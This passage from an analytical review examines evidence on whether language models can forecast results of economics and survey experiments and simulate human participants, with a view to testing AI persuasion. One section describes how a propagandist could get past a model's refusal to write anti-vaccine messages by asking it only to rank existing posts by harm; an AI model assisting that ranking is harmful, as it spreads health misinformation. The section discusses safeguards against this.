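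Language models supplied the ideological labels in that study too, but two economists reviewed a sample of 126 and each accepted more than 93 percent. The study's finding makes it plausible that models' expectations about other contentious subjects affect their forecasts, but it is not evidence that this happens with ethnicity or social norms.

### How much of the 78 percent is forecasting?

Chen and colleagues report no human forecasts or simple rule to compare the models with, so the only baseline is random guessing. They took the idea of altered conclusions from BrainBench, a test in which models and neuroscientists try to tell real study results from fabricated ones. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, the models in that test were right 81 percent of the time and the neuroscientists 63 percent. Without a similar figure for economists,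 it is hard to say whether 78 percent on the economics experiments is impressive.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for this test. Most published findings are effects in one direction or the other, so a person who never chose "no relationship" and picked randomly between the other two options might be right nearly half the time. Always guessing the direction the researchers hoped for would probably do better.

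Lee and colleagues did include a simple baseline in EconCausal, where the models had to choose between a positive effect, a negative effect, no significant effect and a mixed result. The baseline, a statistical model that used only the words in each question, answered 47 percent of the economics questions correctly. The 19 language models averaged 69 percent, so their accuracy didn't come from vocabulary alone. Three economists answered ten questions each and got half right, fewer than the models did on the same questions, but the sample is far too small for a firm comparison.

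Averaged over all the tasks in EconCausal, the models were right on 78 percent of positive effects and 64 percent of negative ones, but on only 19 percent of the cases where the study had found no significant effect. A model can still score well overall because null results make up a small part of the literature. But in a safety test of an AI persuader, a null result is the one that would reassure the developer, so a model that usually misses it would be of little use.

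Null results are also a problem for the three-option design that Chen and colleagues used. If the true conclusion is that a programme had no effect, the "no relationship" version means the same thing, so two answers are right but only one is scored as correct. The researchers found no faults when they checked the false versions by hand, so such cases may have been rare.

The 377 discarded conclusions provide an accidental check on the whole method. GPT-4o was right on 76 percent of the original 1,638 conclusions and on 78 percent of the 1,261 that survived. For both figures to hold, its accuracy on the discarded ones must have been about

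(0.76 × 1,638 − 0.78 × 1,261) / 377 ≈ 0.69.

Because the published figures are rounded, this figure could be anywhere between 65 and 73 percent, and the rewording of 86 conclusions may have shifted it slightly. Yet the statements made no sense or did not appear in the papers. When GPT-4o chose the supposedly true version of a finding that nobody had reported, it was not predicting the result of an experiment. It may have chosen the most plausible of the three statements, or the one that did not read like a distractor. Some of the 377 were perhaps garbled versions of real findings, which would make the figure less surprising. Even so, it suggests that a good part of the 78 percent comes from recognising what a published finding sounds like.

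The descriptions may also have made the task easier. Claude wrote them from finished papers, which included the results. The researchers checked that the descriptions didn't reveal any conclusions, but Claude could still have emphasized the details that turned out to matter. Someone describing a planned experiment wouldn't yet know which details those were.

### Had the models already seen the results?

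Journals had published most of these experiments before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could have seen the results. Chen and colleagues checked for this by comparing accuracy across publication years. If the model were recalling results, it should do worse on papers published after its training data ended. Up to 2023, accuracy was slightly higher for older papers than for recent ones. It was highest for 2024, but that year had few papers. The researchers did not think this pattern suggested severe memorisation.

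Publication year is a poor guide to when an economics result became public. Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022), in *Publishing Economics*, measured delays at five leading journals, most of which supplied some of these experiments. Articles published in 2020 had taken 34 months on average from submission to publication, and only about a tenth had taken 18 months or less. Even a paper that took only 18 months and was published in December 2024 would have been submitted around June 2023. Economists often circulate a draft by then, so nearly all of the 2024 papers could have been in the training data. A comparison by publication year cannot detect contamination if the results in both groups were already public.

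The same researchers had tried to get around this in a smaller study of experiments in marketing and information systems, *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2024). They picked five papers published in 2024 and checked for preprints made public before December 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended, but they missed at least one. The missed preprint, *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?* (Adena and Hager, 2020), reported an experiment on fundraising through Facebook and was revised in 2022. If the draft was in the training data, it did not help much, since only 21 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts for that paper were right.

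Lee and colleagues tested memory more directly by asking models to name the paper behind each of 68 questions. GPT-4o correctly gave the title, an author and the journal for 6 percent of the questions, compared with 78 percent for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model was noticeably more accurate on questions whose papers it could name. But the test cannot rule out contamination, because a model may have learned a finding from its training data without being able to name the source.

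Knowledge of earlier studies can also make a forecast less accurate. Another part of EconCausal showed models the result of a related study before asking about the one in question. When the two studies had different results, seeing the first result cut average accuracy from 56 to 44 percent. Experiments on social norms seem especially prone to this mistake. For instance, the San Marcos and Opower studies found different effects on frugal households, and a model that has learned either result could easily apply it to the other setting.

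### Forecasting an experiment and taking part in it

The 2024 study is more relevant to simulated participants than its successor because it used the same model as both observer and participant. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo in both modes on 15 highly cited field experiments. In observer mode, the model chose among three versions of each conclusion, as in the later paper, and did so 30 times. In participant mode, the researchers addressed the model as "you", described what a person in one group of the experiment would go through, and asked for that person's decision. They ran this five times for each group, compared the groups' averages, and counted a conclusion as reproduced if the difference was in the right direction.

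Observer mode was right 66 percent of the time and participant mode 47.9 percent. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to their prompts, because software lost many details when it rewrote the description of an experiment as instructions to a participant. The gap therefore may not show that language models are better at predicting what people do than at simulating them.

A bigger problem is that five simulated participants per group are far too few. Suppose that 50 percent of people accept an offer in the control group and 60 percent in the treatment group, and that the simulated participants accept with exactly those probabilities. With five in each group, the treatment group would have the higher acceptance rate only 50 percent of the time. The groups would tie 24 percent of the time, which counts as a failure, and the control group would have the higher rate in the remaining 26 percent.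 A perfect simulation of this experiment would therefore score about the same as GPT-4 Turbo did, so its score of 47.9 percent is very weak evidence of how closely the simulated participants resembled people.

The tests for the two modes also differed in other ways. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time in observer mode, but participant mode has only two possible directions to guess. In participant mode, the researchers set aside 10 of the 59 conclusions because the simulated answers could neither confirm nor contradict them. The ranking reversed on the five papers from 2024, where observer mode scored 60 percent and participant mode scored 67 percent.

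Chen and colleagues had already suspected in this study that gender and social norms led to poor forecasts, but they based this on very few experiments. They cite an experiment on gender diversity in business teams, where observer mode was right 27 percent of the time. It was right 75 percent of the time on another gender experiment, which tested whether women avoid negotiating over salaries. Their evidence on social norms came from three experiments, on popularity information, reciprocity and customer-service chatbots, which differ in many ways besides their connection to norms.

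In a rough check using the published results, the correlation between forecasting and role-play scores across the 15 experiments is about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small sample. In the salary experiment, three-quarters of the forecasts were right, but the simulated participants reproduced none of the four conclusions. In the experiment on making customer-service chatbots seem more human, only 32 percent of the forecasts were right, but the simulated participants reproduced both of the conclusions that their answers could test.

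## Forecasts of trials whose results appeared after the models were trained

A model cannot recall a trial's result if that result was not yet public when the model's training data ended. For this reason, Vivalt's November 2026 test of six language models used economics studies whose results first appeared that year. The models predicted the size of each effect, and the newest model's forecasts were clearly closer to the results than those of two simple rules.

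### From a registered plan to a forecast

Economists often register a trial before they run it. Some file only a short description, while others add a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the outcomes and statistical methods. Vivalt looked for studies with new results in the American Economic Association's trial registry and on the Open Science Framework, where researchers in many fields post such plans. Of 100 candidates, 39 met the requirements on timing and detail, and 37 of those were randomised. Their subjects include AI tutoring, HIV medication and newspaper subscriptions.

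Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the trial plans, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. Neither model saw the resulting papers. One question is by how many percentage points a group of pricing conditions would change the probability that a shop visitor buys something.

The plans yielded 14,103 questions, but most had no matching number in the finished papers. Vivalt paired each remaining question with a single result and scored the match from 0 to 100, based on how well the intervention, outcome, sample, period and unit agreed. Vivalt scored the matches without access to the forecasts, so no question could be discarded because its forecast was bad. Of the 5,307 matched pairs, 3,171 had enough information to convert the result to standard deviations. Vivalt then removed poor matches, quantities that were not treatment effects, and one unusual type of comparison, which left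 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

The models then made their forecasts without access to the web.

### Screening for leaked results

Vivalt evaluated each model only on papers that appeared after its training data ended. The eligible papers began in January 2026 for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in February for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and in May for GPT-6 Astra.

Results can leak before a paper is released, so Vivalt searched conference abstracts, slides, CVs and news reports, and excluded the whole paper if any of its results might have leaked. Vivalt excluded one paper because an author had described a finding in the media, although the author had not named the experiment. The models also had to report any results they remembered. They reported none for the 39 papers but some for the excluded papers, so this check can evidently catch leaks.

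A check for leaked results may miss some, but leaked results should produce unusually accurate forecasts. Vivalt removed the most accurately forecast papers one at a time, up to half of the sample, and the models still predicted the remaining results better than a forecast based on the average effect in other papers.

The plans could also reveal results. The plan for a trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, dates from May 2026, two years after the researchers first registered the trial. It included tables of statistics on how much students had used the platform, which Vivalt deleted before the models were given the plan. Some researchers may still have revised their plans after seeing results, although excluding the two papers that needed such deletions made little difference.

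### How large the errors were

GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 SD and its average error was 0.098 SD. On an outcome with an SD of 20 points, like the hypothetical investment allocations, those errors would be about 1 and 2 points.

Vivalt's main measure is the mean squared error (MSE), which squares each error before averaging, so that large misses count for more. Two forecasters can have the same average error of 0.1 SD and very different MSEs:

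Errors of 0.1 and 0.1: (0.01 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.01

Errors of 0 and 0.2: (0 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.02

The table compares the six models' forecasts for the papers from May onward with those of two simple rules. One rule always predicts zero, and the other predicts the average effect found in the other papers. Every paper has the same weight, however many questions it supplied.

| Forecaster | MSE |
|---|---|
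| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average of other papers | 0.035 |
| Always zero | 0.040 |

Some of Astra's error comes from noise in the trials. Each trial measures only a sample of people, so even a forecaster who knew the true effect would miss the reported one. Vivalt corrected for this by subtracting each estimate's squared standard error (a measure of that noise) from the squared forecast error. On the 538 questions where this was possible, Astra's MSE fell from 0.024 to 0.015, so noise accounted for roughly two-fifths of the original error. A forecast of zero for every question had a corrected MSE of 0.038.

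These results replace much of the evidence from 2025, when Chen and colleagues could test only whether models predicted the direction of effects and could not rule out contamination. They do not show whether Astra would beat GPT-4o's 78 percent accuracy on direction, because a squared error does not determine the share of directions predicted correctly.

The table also doesn't reliably show which of the recent models is best. When Vivalt reran Fable 5 on the same questions, using the larger sample from February onward, its MSE changed from 0.032 to 0.030. That change is larger than any difference between the four most recent models on that sample. Only GPT-5.1 had a clearly higher error.

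### Confidence and repeated answers

A forecast is more useful if it comes with a reliable warning when it is likely to be wrong. Vivalt tested this with the range between each forecast's 10th and 90th percentiles, which should contain the reported effect 80 percent of the time. For five models, the range contained the effect between 74.7 and 82.9 percent of the time, and chance could explain the differences from 80 percent. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, and its ranges contained the effect only 65.3 percent of the time.

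Wider ranges also tended to go with larger errors. This differs markedly from GPT-4o, which rarely chose "unknown" in EconCausal, and from the human forecasters in DellaVigna and Vivalt's study, among whom higher confidence went with lower accuracy. But models could produce part of this link by giving wider ranges for small trials, whose results are noisy and hard to predict even when the intervention is well understood. The link therefore doesn't prove that models can tell which interventions will surprise people.

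The models gave nearly the same forecasts when Vivalt repeated the requests. Astra's forecasts changed by 0.011 SD on average, about a ninth of its average error, and the correlation between its two runs was 0.99. Averaging many runs would therefore remove very little of the error.

Agreement between runs can also be a misleading sign of confidence. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, examined this using A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a web page and counts how many buy or sign up. Gemini 3 Flash was shown screenshots from 330 tests and repeatedly picked which version it judged had won. Its accuracy was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.14 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On the tests with statistically significant results, kappa was 0.11, which could be luck.

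When Dooskin counted only the half of the tests in which the votes leaned strongly one way, kappa on the significant results rose to 0.31. The improvement did not reappear in a separate set of tests, where 33 unanimous verdicts had a kappa of −0.10, though that is too few verdicts to be conclusive. An earlier run had also reached verdicts on 31 of those tests, and the two runs agreed on all of them. Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that uses language models to evaluate web pages, so these poor results are easier to believe than good ones would have been.

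### A few papers account for much of the error

Astra's average error is nearly twice its median error, which means that most forecasts were close and a minority missed by a lot. Vivalt attributes the overall MSE to a few outlier papers. The published figures give a rough idea of how much one paper can matter. Leaving out one paper at a time changed Astra's MSE to between 0.018 and 0.022. For it to fall from 0.0213 to 0.018, the missing paper must have had an MSE of about

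21 × 0.0213 − 20 × 0.018 ≈ 0.087,

or about a fifth of the total for all 21 papers. If the error were spread evenly, each paper would contribute about a twentieth.

GPT-4o's errors on the 276 older experiments were also concentrated, since it got some conclusions wrong almost every time. Forecasts have improved on average since then, but the forecast for a particular trial may still be far off. Any forecaster's errors will probably be somewhat concentrated, because papers that report large effects leave more room for large errors.

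Vivalt does not break the errors down by subject, so we cannot tell whether the badly forecast papers have a subject in common. The results therefore neither support nor refute the earlier claim that models struggle with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

In any case, the sample would be a poor test of that claim for ethnicity. An audit of nursing homes supplied 275 of Astra's 862 questions, and the plan given to the models listed racial gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three outcomes from a pilot. The plan for a smaller experiment on prejudice quoted effects from earlier research on discrimination. If the models did well on these studies, they may have done so by staying close to those numbers. That can be sensible, though the human forecasters in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* ignored their pilot.

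A Brazilian experiment with newspaper subscriptions supplied another 319 questions, and its plan also described a pilot. The two trials account for more than two-thirds of Astra's 862 questions, so the effective sample size is smaller than 862. Giving every paper equal weight limits the two trials' influence. When Vivalt left out all the papers whose plans reported pilot findings, Astra's MSE was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the average of other papers, so its advantage does not depend on pilots.

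### How hard was the test?

Only about a tenth of the original questions reached the final sample, and they may have been easier than the rest. The sample included only questions for which researchers had described the trial well and later reported the outcome they had planned to measure. Forecast errors tended to be smaller for studies with longer plans, although the pattern varied between models. Vivalt sees this as a reason for researchers to write fuller plans. For the same reason, the models might do worse on a vaguely described intervention, such as a persuasion tactic that nobody has tried.

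Small errors are also easier to achieve when the true effects are small. In Vivalt's comparison with older research, predicting one development study from others of the same kind gave an MSE of 0.095, more than four times Astra's, but the effects in those studies were larger. After Vivalt scaled those effects down to match the trials from May onward, the MSE was 0.035, and the difference from Astra could have been due to chance (p = 0.116). On the larger sample from February onward, four of the five eligible models beat the rescaled figure by more than chance would readily explain.

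Astra's median error is about as large as the racial gap at large employers, so a forecast with a typical error could miss such a gap entirely. In Dooskin's A/B tests, by contrast, the model has to name a winner even when the two pages perform almost equally well. This difference may partly explain why the same kind of technology looks so much better in one test than in the other.

Vivalt did not collect human forecasts of the same trials, so the study cannot show whether economists would have done better. Experts do misjudge new trials. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that virologists greatly overestimated how well people would do in a trial of AI assistance with laboratory work.

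### Other forecasts of results that did not yet exist

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and models to predict which live campaigns on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products, would raise the most money. The campaigns were still running, so nobody could have known the results. Among 346 experienced managers and three investors with MBAs, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. This is strong evidence that models can judge new ventures, but the study didn't test whether they can predict a treatment effect, such as how much a change to a campaign would help.

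A model might predict a trial's result without considering the treatment, by recalling what trials of that type tend to find. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tested for this in medicine by replacing the drug in a trial's description with an unrelated one, such as an allergy drug in a trial on heart disease or diabetes. The predicted effects shrank, as they should if the forecasts depend partly on the drug. The evidence was weaker for 217 comparisons that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen in training. The model's estimated skill at taking the drug into account was positive there, but the margin of error reached zero. Vivalt's study has no test with swapped interventions.

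Further training on the results of past experiments may also improve forecasts. In *Predicting Causal Effects from Natural Language Queries using Structured Representations*, Martinelli, Piriyatamwong and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way had absolute errors 27 to 71 percent smaller than those of models that were only prompted.

The Agency Fund's upcoming *Prediction Tournament* is a larger test on unfinished social science trials. The organisers plan to give entrants the pre-analysis plans in December 2026, collect forecasts by March 2027 and score them as results arrive during the year. The pilot has $500,000 in prizes. The organisers will drop any trial whose results are shared before the deadline, which removes most of the uncertainty about leaks.

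### From an average effect to a person

Even perfect scores in such a tournament would not show that a model can simulate a participant. In the nursing-home audit, the forecaster could start from the pilot's racial gaps and adjust them for the full study, whereas a simulated nursing-home employee would have to answer each enquiry without knowing the pilot's results.

The simulated employee would also have to get more right than a forecast does. If homes answered 60 percent of enquiries from White applicants and 45 percent of those from Black applicants, a forecast of a 15-point gap would be correct, but it would be equally correct if the rates were 30 and 15 percent. A simulation has to reproduce the rates themselves and the differences between kinds of homes.

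*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that simulated answers in three datasets on climate attitudes and behaviour could have realistic statistical patterns and still give inaccurate treatment effects. The study used lightweight versions of three models, so it is uncertain whether larger ones have the same problem.

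## Survey and laboratory experiments repeated with simulated respondents

In a study published in *Nature*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer (2026) repeated 70 American survey experiments with GPT-4 answering in place of the respondents. The simulated answers separated strong interventions from weak ones well but made their effects look about twice as large as they were. The original experiments had nationally representative samples with 119,330 participants and supplied 469 treatment effects for the comparison.

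For each experiment, the researchers described a representative range of hypothetical Americans to the model, added a message from the experiment and a survey question, and asked how each person would respond. They then compared the average answers across conditions, as in the human study.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper from the project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and human results for a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so recall does not explain the result. The simulation was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. In a commentary on the *Nature* study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that combining the two gave better predictions than either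 alone.

Correlations were lower on 15 megastudies with 606 effects, although pooled expert forecasts again did about equally well. One likely reason is that the interventions in a megastudy all aim at the same outcome, so their effects differ less from one another. If s is the SD of the true effects and e is the SD of the model's errors, and the errors are unrelated to the effects, the correlation is

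r = s / √(s² + e²).

A correlation of 0.85 means that the spread of the prediction errors (e) is about 0.62 times the spread of the actual effects (s). If the effects in a megastudy differ only half as much while the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.62²) ≈ 0.63. A developer who compares ten ways of persuading people to invest in a risky fund is in much the same position as the organiser of a megastudy, and should expect the lower accuracy.

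### Finding the most harmful posts

A simulated audience can also help someone who wants to do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 could identify which existing social media posts would most reduce people's intentions to get a COVID vaccine. A model may refuse to write anti-vaccine messages, but a propagandist who already has many of them only needs help choosing the most effective. That request may not look suspicious, because a health agency could make the same one to decide which false posts to answer first. Bickley argues that safeguards may therefore have to cover ranking and targeting as well as writing.

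The twofold error in size doesn't prevent misuse, because a propagandist choosing which post to spread only needs the simulation to rank the posts correctly. A developer deciding whether a model is too persuasive to release also needs the size of the effect, so a simulation accurate enough for the propagandist could still be too inaccurate for the safety test. The vaccine test is limited as evidence of danger because it measured only what people said they intended to do, and because the chosen post can be no more harmful than the worst one available.

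### Significant effects where people showed none

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 to repeat 156 experiments from psychology and management. Participants in these experiments read about an invented situation and say how they would judge it or what they would do. The team chose this type of study because human respondents, like the models, have to imagine the situation, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*.

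The models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects but only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. An example is the finding that better credentials helped White applicants more than Black ones. The simulated effects were two to three times too large. The models also produced significant effects in 68 to 83 percent of cases where the original study had found none.

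These figures mean that the models produced significant results about as often when people had shown no effect as when they had. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 interventions, of which 50 work. At the middle of each range, about 39 of the 50 that work would come out significant, and so would about 38 of the 50 that don't. A significant result would therefore raise the chance that an intervention works from 50 percent to only about 51 percent. This calculation slightly understates the models' performance if Cui and colleagues counted an effect as reproduced only when it also had the right direction, but the researcher would still learn very little from the simulated results.

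When simulated participants show an effect that the original study didn't find, the human sample may have been too small to detect it. Cui and colleagues also suggest that simulated data may contain less noise. An experiment in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) makes this explanation less convincing. Among about 1,000 people, the effect was 0.04 SD and far from significant. It was significant in both sets of simulated participants, at 0.23 SD for those with demographic descriptions and −0.16 SD for those with survey answers. Because these two effects point in opposite directions, they can't both be real effects that the human sample missed.

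### How a correlation can hide these errors

Simulated effects can correlate highly with human effects and still include false positives, as a hypothetical set of four interventions shows. Each intervention is tested on 500 people per group, so an effect has to exceed about 0.12 SD to be statistically significant.

| Intervention | Effect on people | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 SD | 0.15 SD |
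| B | 0.10 SD | 0.30 SD |
| C | 0.20 SD | 0.55 SD |
| D | 0.30 SD | 0.70 SD |

The simulated and human effects have a correlation of 0.99, but every simulated effect is more than twice the human one, and A and B are significant only in the simulation. B is significant there because the simulation triples a small effect. A has no effect on people, so multiplication can't explain its result. The simulation also adds a constant to every effect. Neither this addition nor the multiplication changes the correlation.

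The experiment with the contradictory results shows the same thing with real data. For two groups of n people each, the test statistic is approximately

z = d × √(n / 2),

where d is the effect in SD units and a z beyond 1.96 counts as significant. With 526 people per group, the human effect gives 0.04 × 16.2 = 0.65, and the demographic simulation gives 0.23 × 16.2 = 3.7. Across the five experiments in the study, the correlation between simulated and human effects was still between 0.91 and 0.94 for every kind of simulation for which Park and colleagues report one. The human effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.90 SD, and a false effect at the bottom of such a wide range hardly disturbs the correlation.

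If simulated participants' answers vary less than people's, a difference between groups can be statistically significant only in the simulation, even if its size is right. Suppose that two groups of 200 people differ by 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, and that people's answers have an SD of 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/200) = 0.15, so z is 0.67 and the difference is not significant. If simulated answers have an SD of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.05 and z rises to 2, which is significant at the 5% level. In Tsinghua University's account, Li Ning, who led the replication of the 156 experiments, attributes the false positives partly to this low variation within groups, which arises because repeated calls go to essentially one model.

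Reduced variation can't be the whole explanation, though. Park and colleagues found that simulations based on demographics overestimated effects, measured in SDs, by a median factor of 8.2. The same simulations' answers to survey questions had 70 percent of the human SD. If the same was true in the experiments, reduced variation would inflate effects by a factor of only 1 / 0.70 ≈ 1.4. Most of the excess must come from the models reacting more strongly than people to the difference between conditions. Some of it may come from the materials. Li's team added explanations and highlighted information that people tend to skim past, so its simulated participants read clearer versions of the scenarios than the original participants did.

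The factor also varies too much between studies to be used as a general correction. A developer who halved the effects found by Park and colleagues, as the *Nature* result suggests, would still overestimate them about fourfold. To find the right correction for a new study, a developer needs some human responses to that study.

### Safe answers on sensitive subjects

The evidence that ethnicity and ethics cause problems is stronger for simulated participants than for model forecasts. Chen and colleagues blamed these topics for forecasting errors, but their regressions gave the claim little support. Cui and colleagues found significantly lower replication rates in studies on race, gender and ethics. The models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms, which Li attributes to safeguards that companies build into them.

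This could make a model's forecasts very different from its role-play. A model that has read about the résumé experiments can forecast that employers will favour White-sounding names, but when it plays an employer reading Lakisha Washington's résumé, it may treat her exactly as it would treat Emily Walsh.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reports that simulated answers tracked people's answers less well on outcomes where one response was clearly more socially desirable, and that the simulated participants seemed to lean toward that response. They also expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts, and more willingness to pay taxes for better healthcare. But they were more accepting of hiring algorithms and less bothered by targeted advertising, so they did not always err toward caution.

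### Simulating particular people

Researchers noticed early on that general-purpose models give answers that vary too little. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) called this "diminished diversity-of-thought" in a study of GPT-3.5. One possible remedy is to give the model much more information about each person. A digital twin, built from a real person's earlier answers or interviews, should in theory reflect that person's peculiarities.

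Peng and colleagues tested this in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including willingness to share an article and interest in a particular job. Their 1,784 participants had each already answered more than 500 questions on subjects including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. GPT-4.1 received all of a person's earlier answers and then took the same new studies as that person's "twin". To calculate accuracy, the researchers divided the average gap between the person's and the twin's answers by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 has an accuracy of 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

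| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly above the 0.734 reached by a model with no information about the person, and random answers reach 0.629. The correlation shows a clearer benefit from the extra information. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic simulations might answer 3 for both, while twins might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of answers are off by one point on average, but only the twins' answers put the two people in the right order.

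The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information (an average gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Peng and colleagues also tried the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any setup was 0.232, with GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero.

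Even the averages were not very accurate. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 SD, which is a squared error of about 0.12, or 1/8. The average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of 1/n in the same units, so the roughly 700 twins in an average study estimated the population's answer about as accurately as eight randomly chosen people would.

### Why interviews did better

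Park and colleagues got much better results with 1,052 Americans, each of whom had talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and completed several surveys. The current version of their study uses Claude Opus 5.5. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, simulations based on demographics matched the person's answer 60.4 percent of the time, and simulations based on both interviews and surveys matched it 72.8 percent. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 79.5 percent of their answers.

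Always choosing the most common answer in the sample would have been right 59.3 percent of the time, so demographics contributed almost nothing. The combined simulation predicted individuals better, beating that rule by 13.5 points, or two-thirds of the roughly 20-point gap between the rule and people's own consistency. Its answers had 87 percent of the human standard deviation, up from 70 percent with demographics alone, and were closer to the person's own answers than to those of a generic simulation.

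The difference from Peng and colleagues' results probably has several causes, possibly including the more recent model. Another is how closely the new questions relate to the information in the prompt. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Many of the outcomes in the 19 studies, such as reactions to unfamiliar products and technologies, were less closely related to anything the participants had said about themselves. A developer testing a new persuasion tactic is in a situation more like that of the 19 studies.

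The interviews also did not improve predictions of choices with real money at stake. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for simulations based on demographics and 0.29 for those based on interviews and surveys. Predicting the sample average for every participant gave an error of 0.28. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most.

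Excessive rationality is a particular problem for studying manipulation, which often works by exploiting mistakes in reasoning. The twins in Peng and colleagues' study did not show the attraction effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more appealing. They strongly showed the default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a well-known experiment, but not in a newly designed one. The researchers attribute this difference to contamination, since the models' training data probably included descriptions of the well-known experiment. A simulated target might therefore fall for well-known manipulation techniques but resist new ones that work on people.

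### An audience that reacts too often

Researchers can also test digital copies on how they react to social media posts. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* compared 27 models with 1,511 Serbian adults who had each responded to 56 posts. People ignored 30 percent of the posts and disliked 20 percent, while the simulated users ignored 17 percent and disliked 36 percent.

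Many real users scroll past a post without responding. A simulated audience that turns this indifference into approval or anger therefore exaggerates the post's influence in a test of online persuasion.

When the researchers left only "like" and "dislike" as options, GPT-5.2 was right 67 percent of the time, while always predicting "like" would have been right 70 percent of the time. They therefore also used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for any strategy that ignores the post and the person, and 1 for perfect prediction. The simulated users reached 0.29, which is clearly better than chance. An ordinary statistical classifier based on the words in the posts and the personal descriptions reached 0.36. The classifier had trained on the same people's real reactions to other posts, so the comparison shows that a much simpler program can do better when some human data is available,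 but not that the language models understood the posts less well. Adding people's attitudes to the demographic descriptions made almost no difference to the two best models.

### Training on past experiments

Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training it on individual answers from earlier experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the SocSci210 dataset for this purpose in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. The dataset contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments.

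Kolluri and colleagues' best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, matched the distribution of human answers 36 percent more closely than the model they started from, on studies that were not in its training data. It was also 13 percent closer than GPT-4o, which is impressive for a fairly small model, although GPT-4o is now old. These percentages are relative improvements, so they don't measure how much error remains. For example, a 36 percent improvement would reduce a distance of 0.25 from the human distribution to 0.16. But the measure compares whole distributions of answers, so it at least penalises a model for giving everyone the average response.

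A model can score well on measures of individual error by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the interviews, surveys and answers of other participants. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent, and the spread of its answers became more realistic. In the economic games, it achieved a lower average error (0.24) than any of the prompted simulations by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

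Fine-tuning also may not carry over to new situations. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a model trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than existing cognitive models did, and it handled modified versions of the tasks. But the digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest this may be because Centaur is built on an older model, or because of how they formatted the questions.

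*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) slightly reworded moral scenarios in ways that greatly changed their meaning, and found that the answers of models, including Centaur, then differed notably from people's. Persuasion often depends on such small changes. For example, a cautious investor would treat "this fund has never lost money" very differently from "this fund has rarely lost money".

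### A three-point shift

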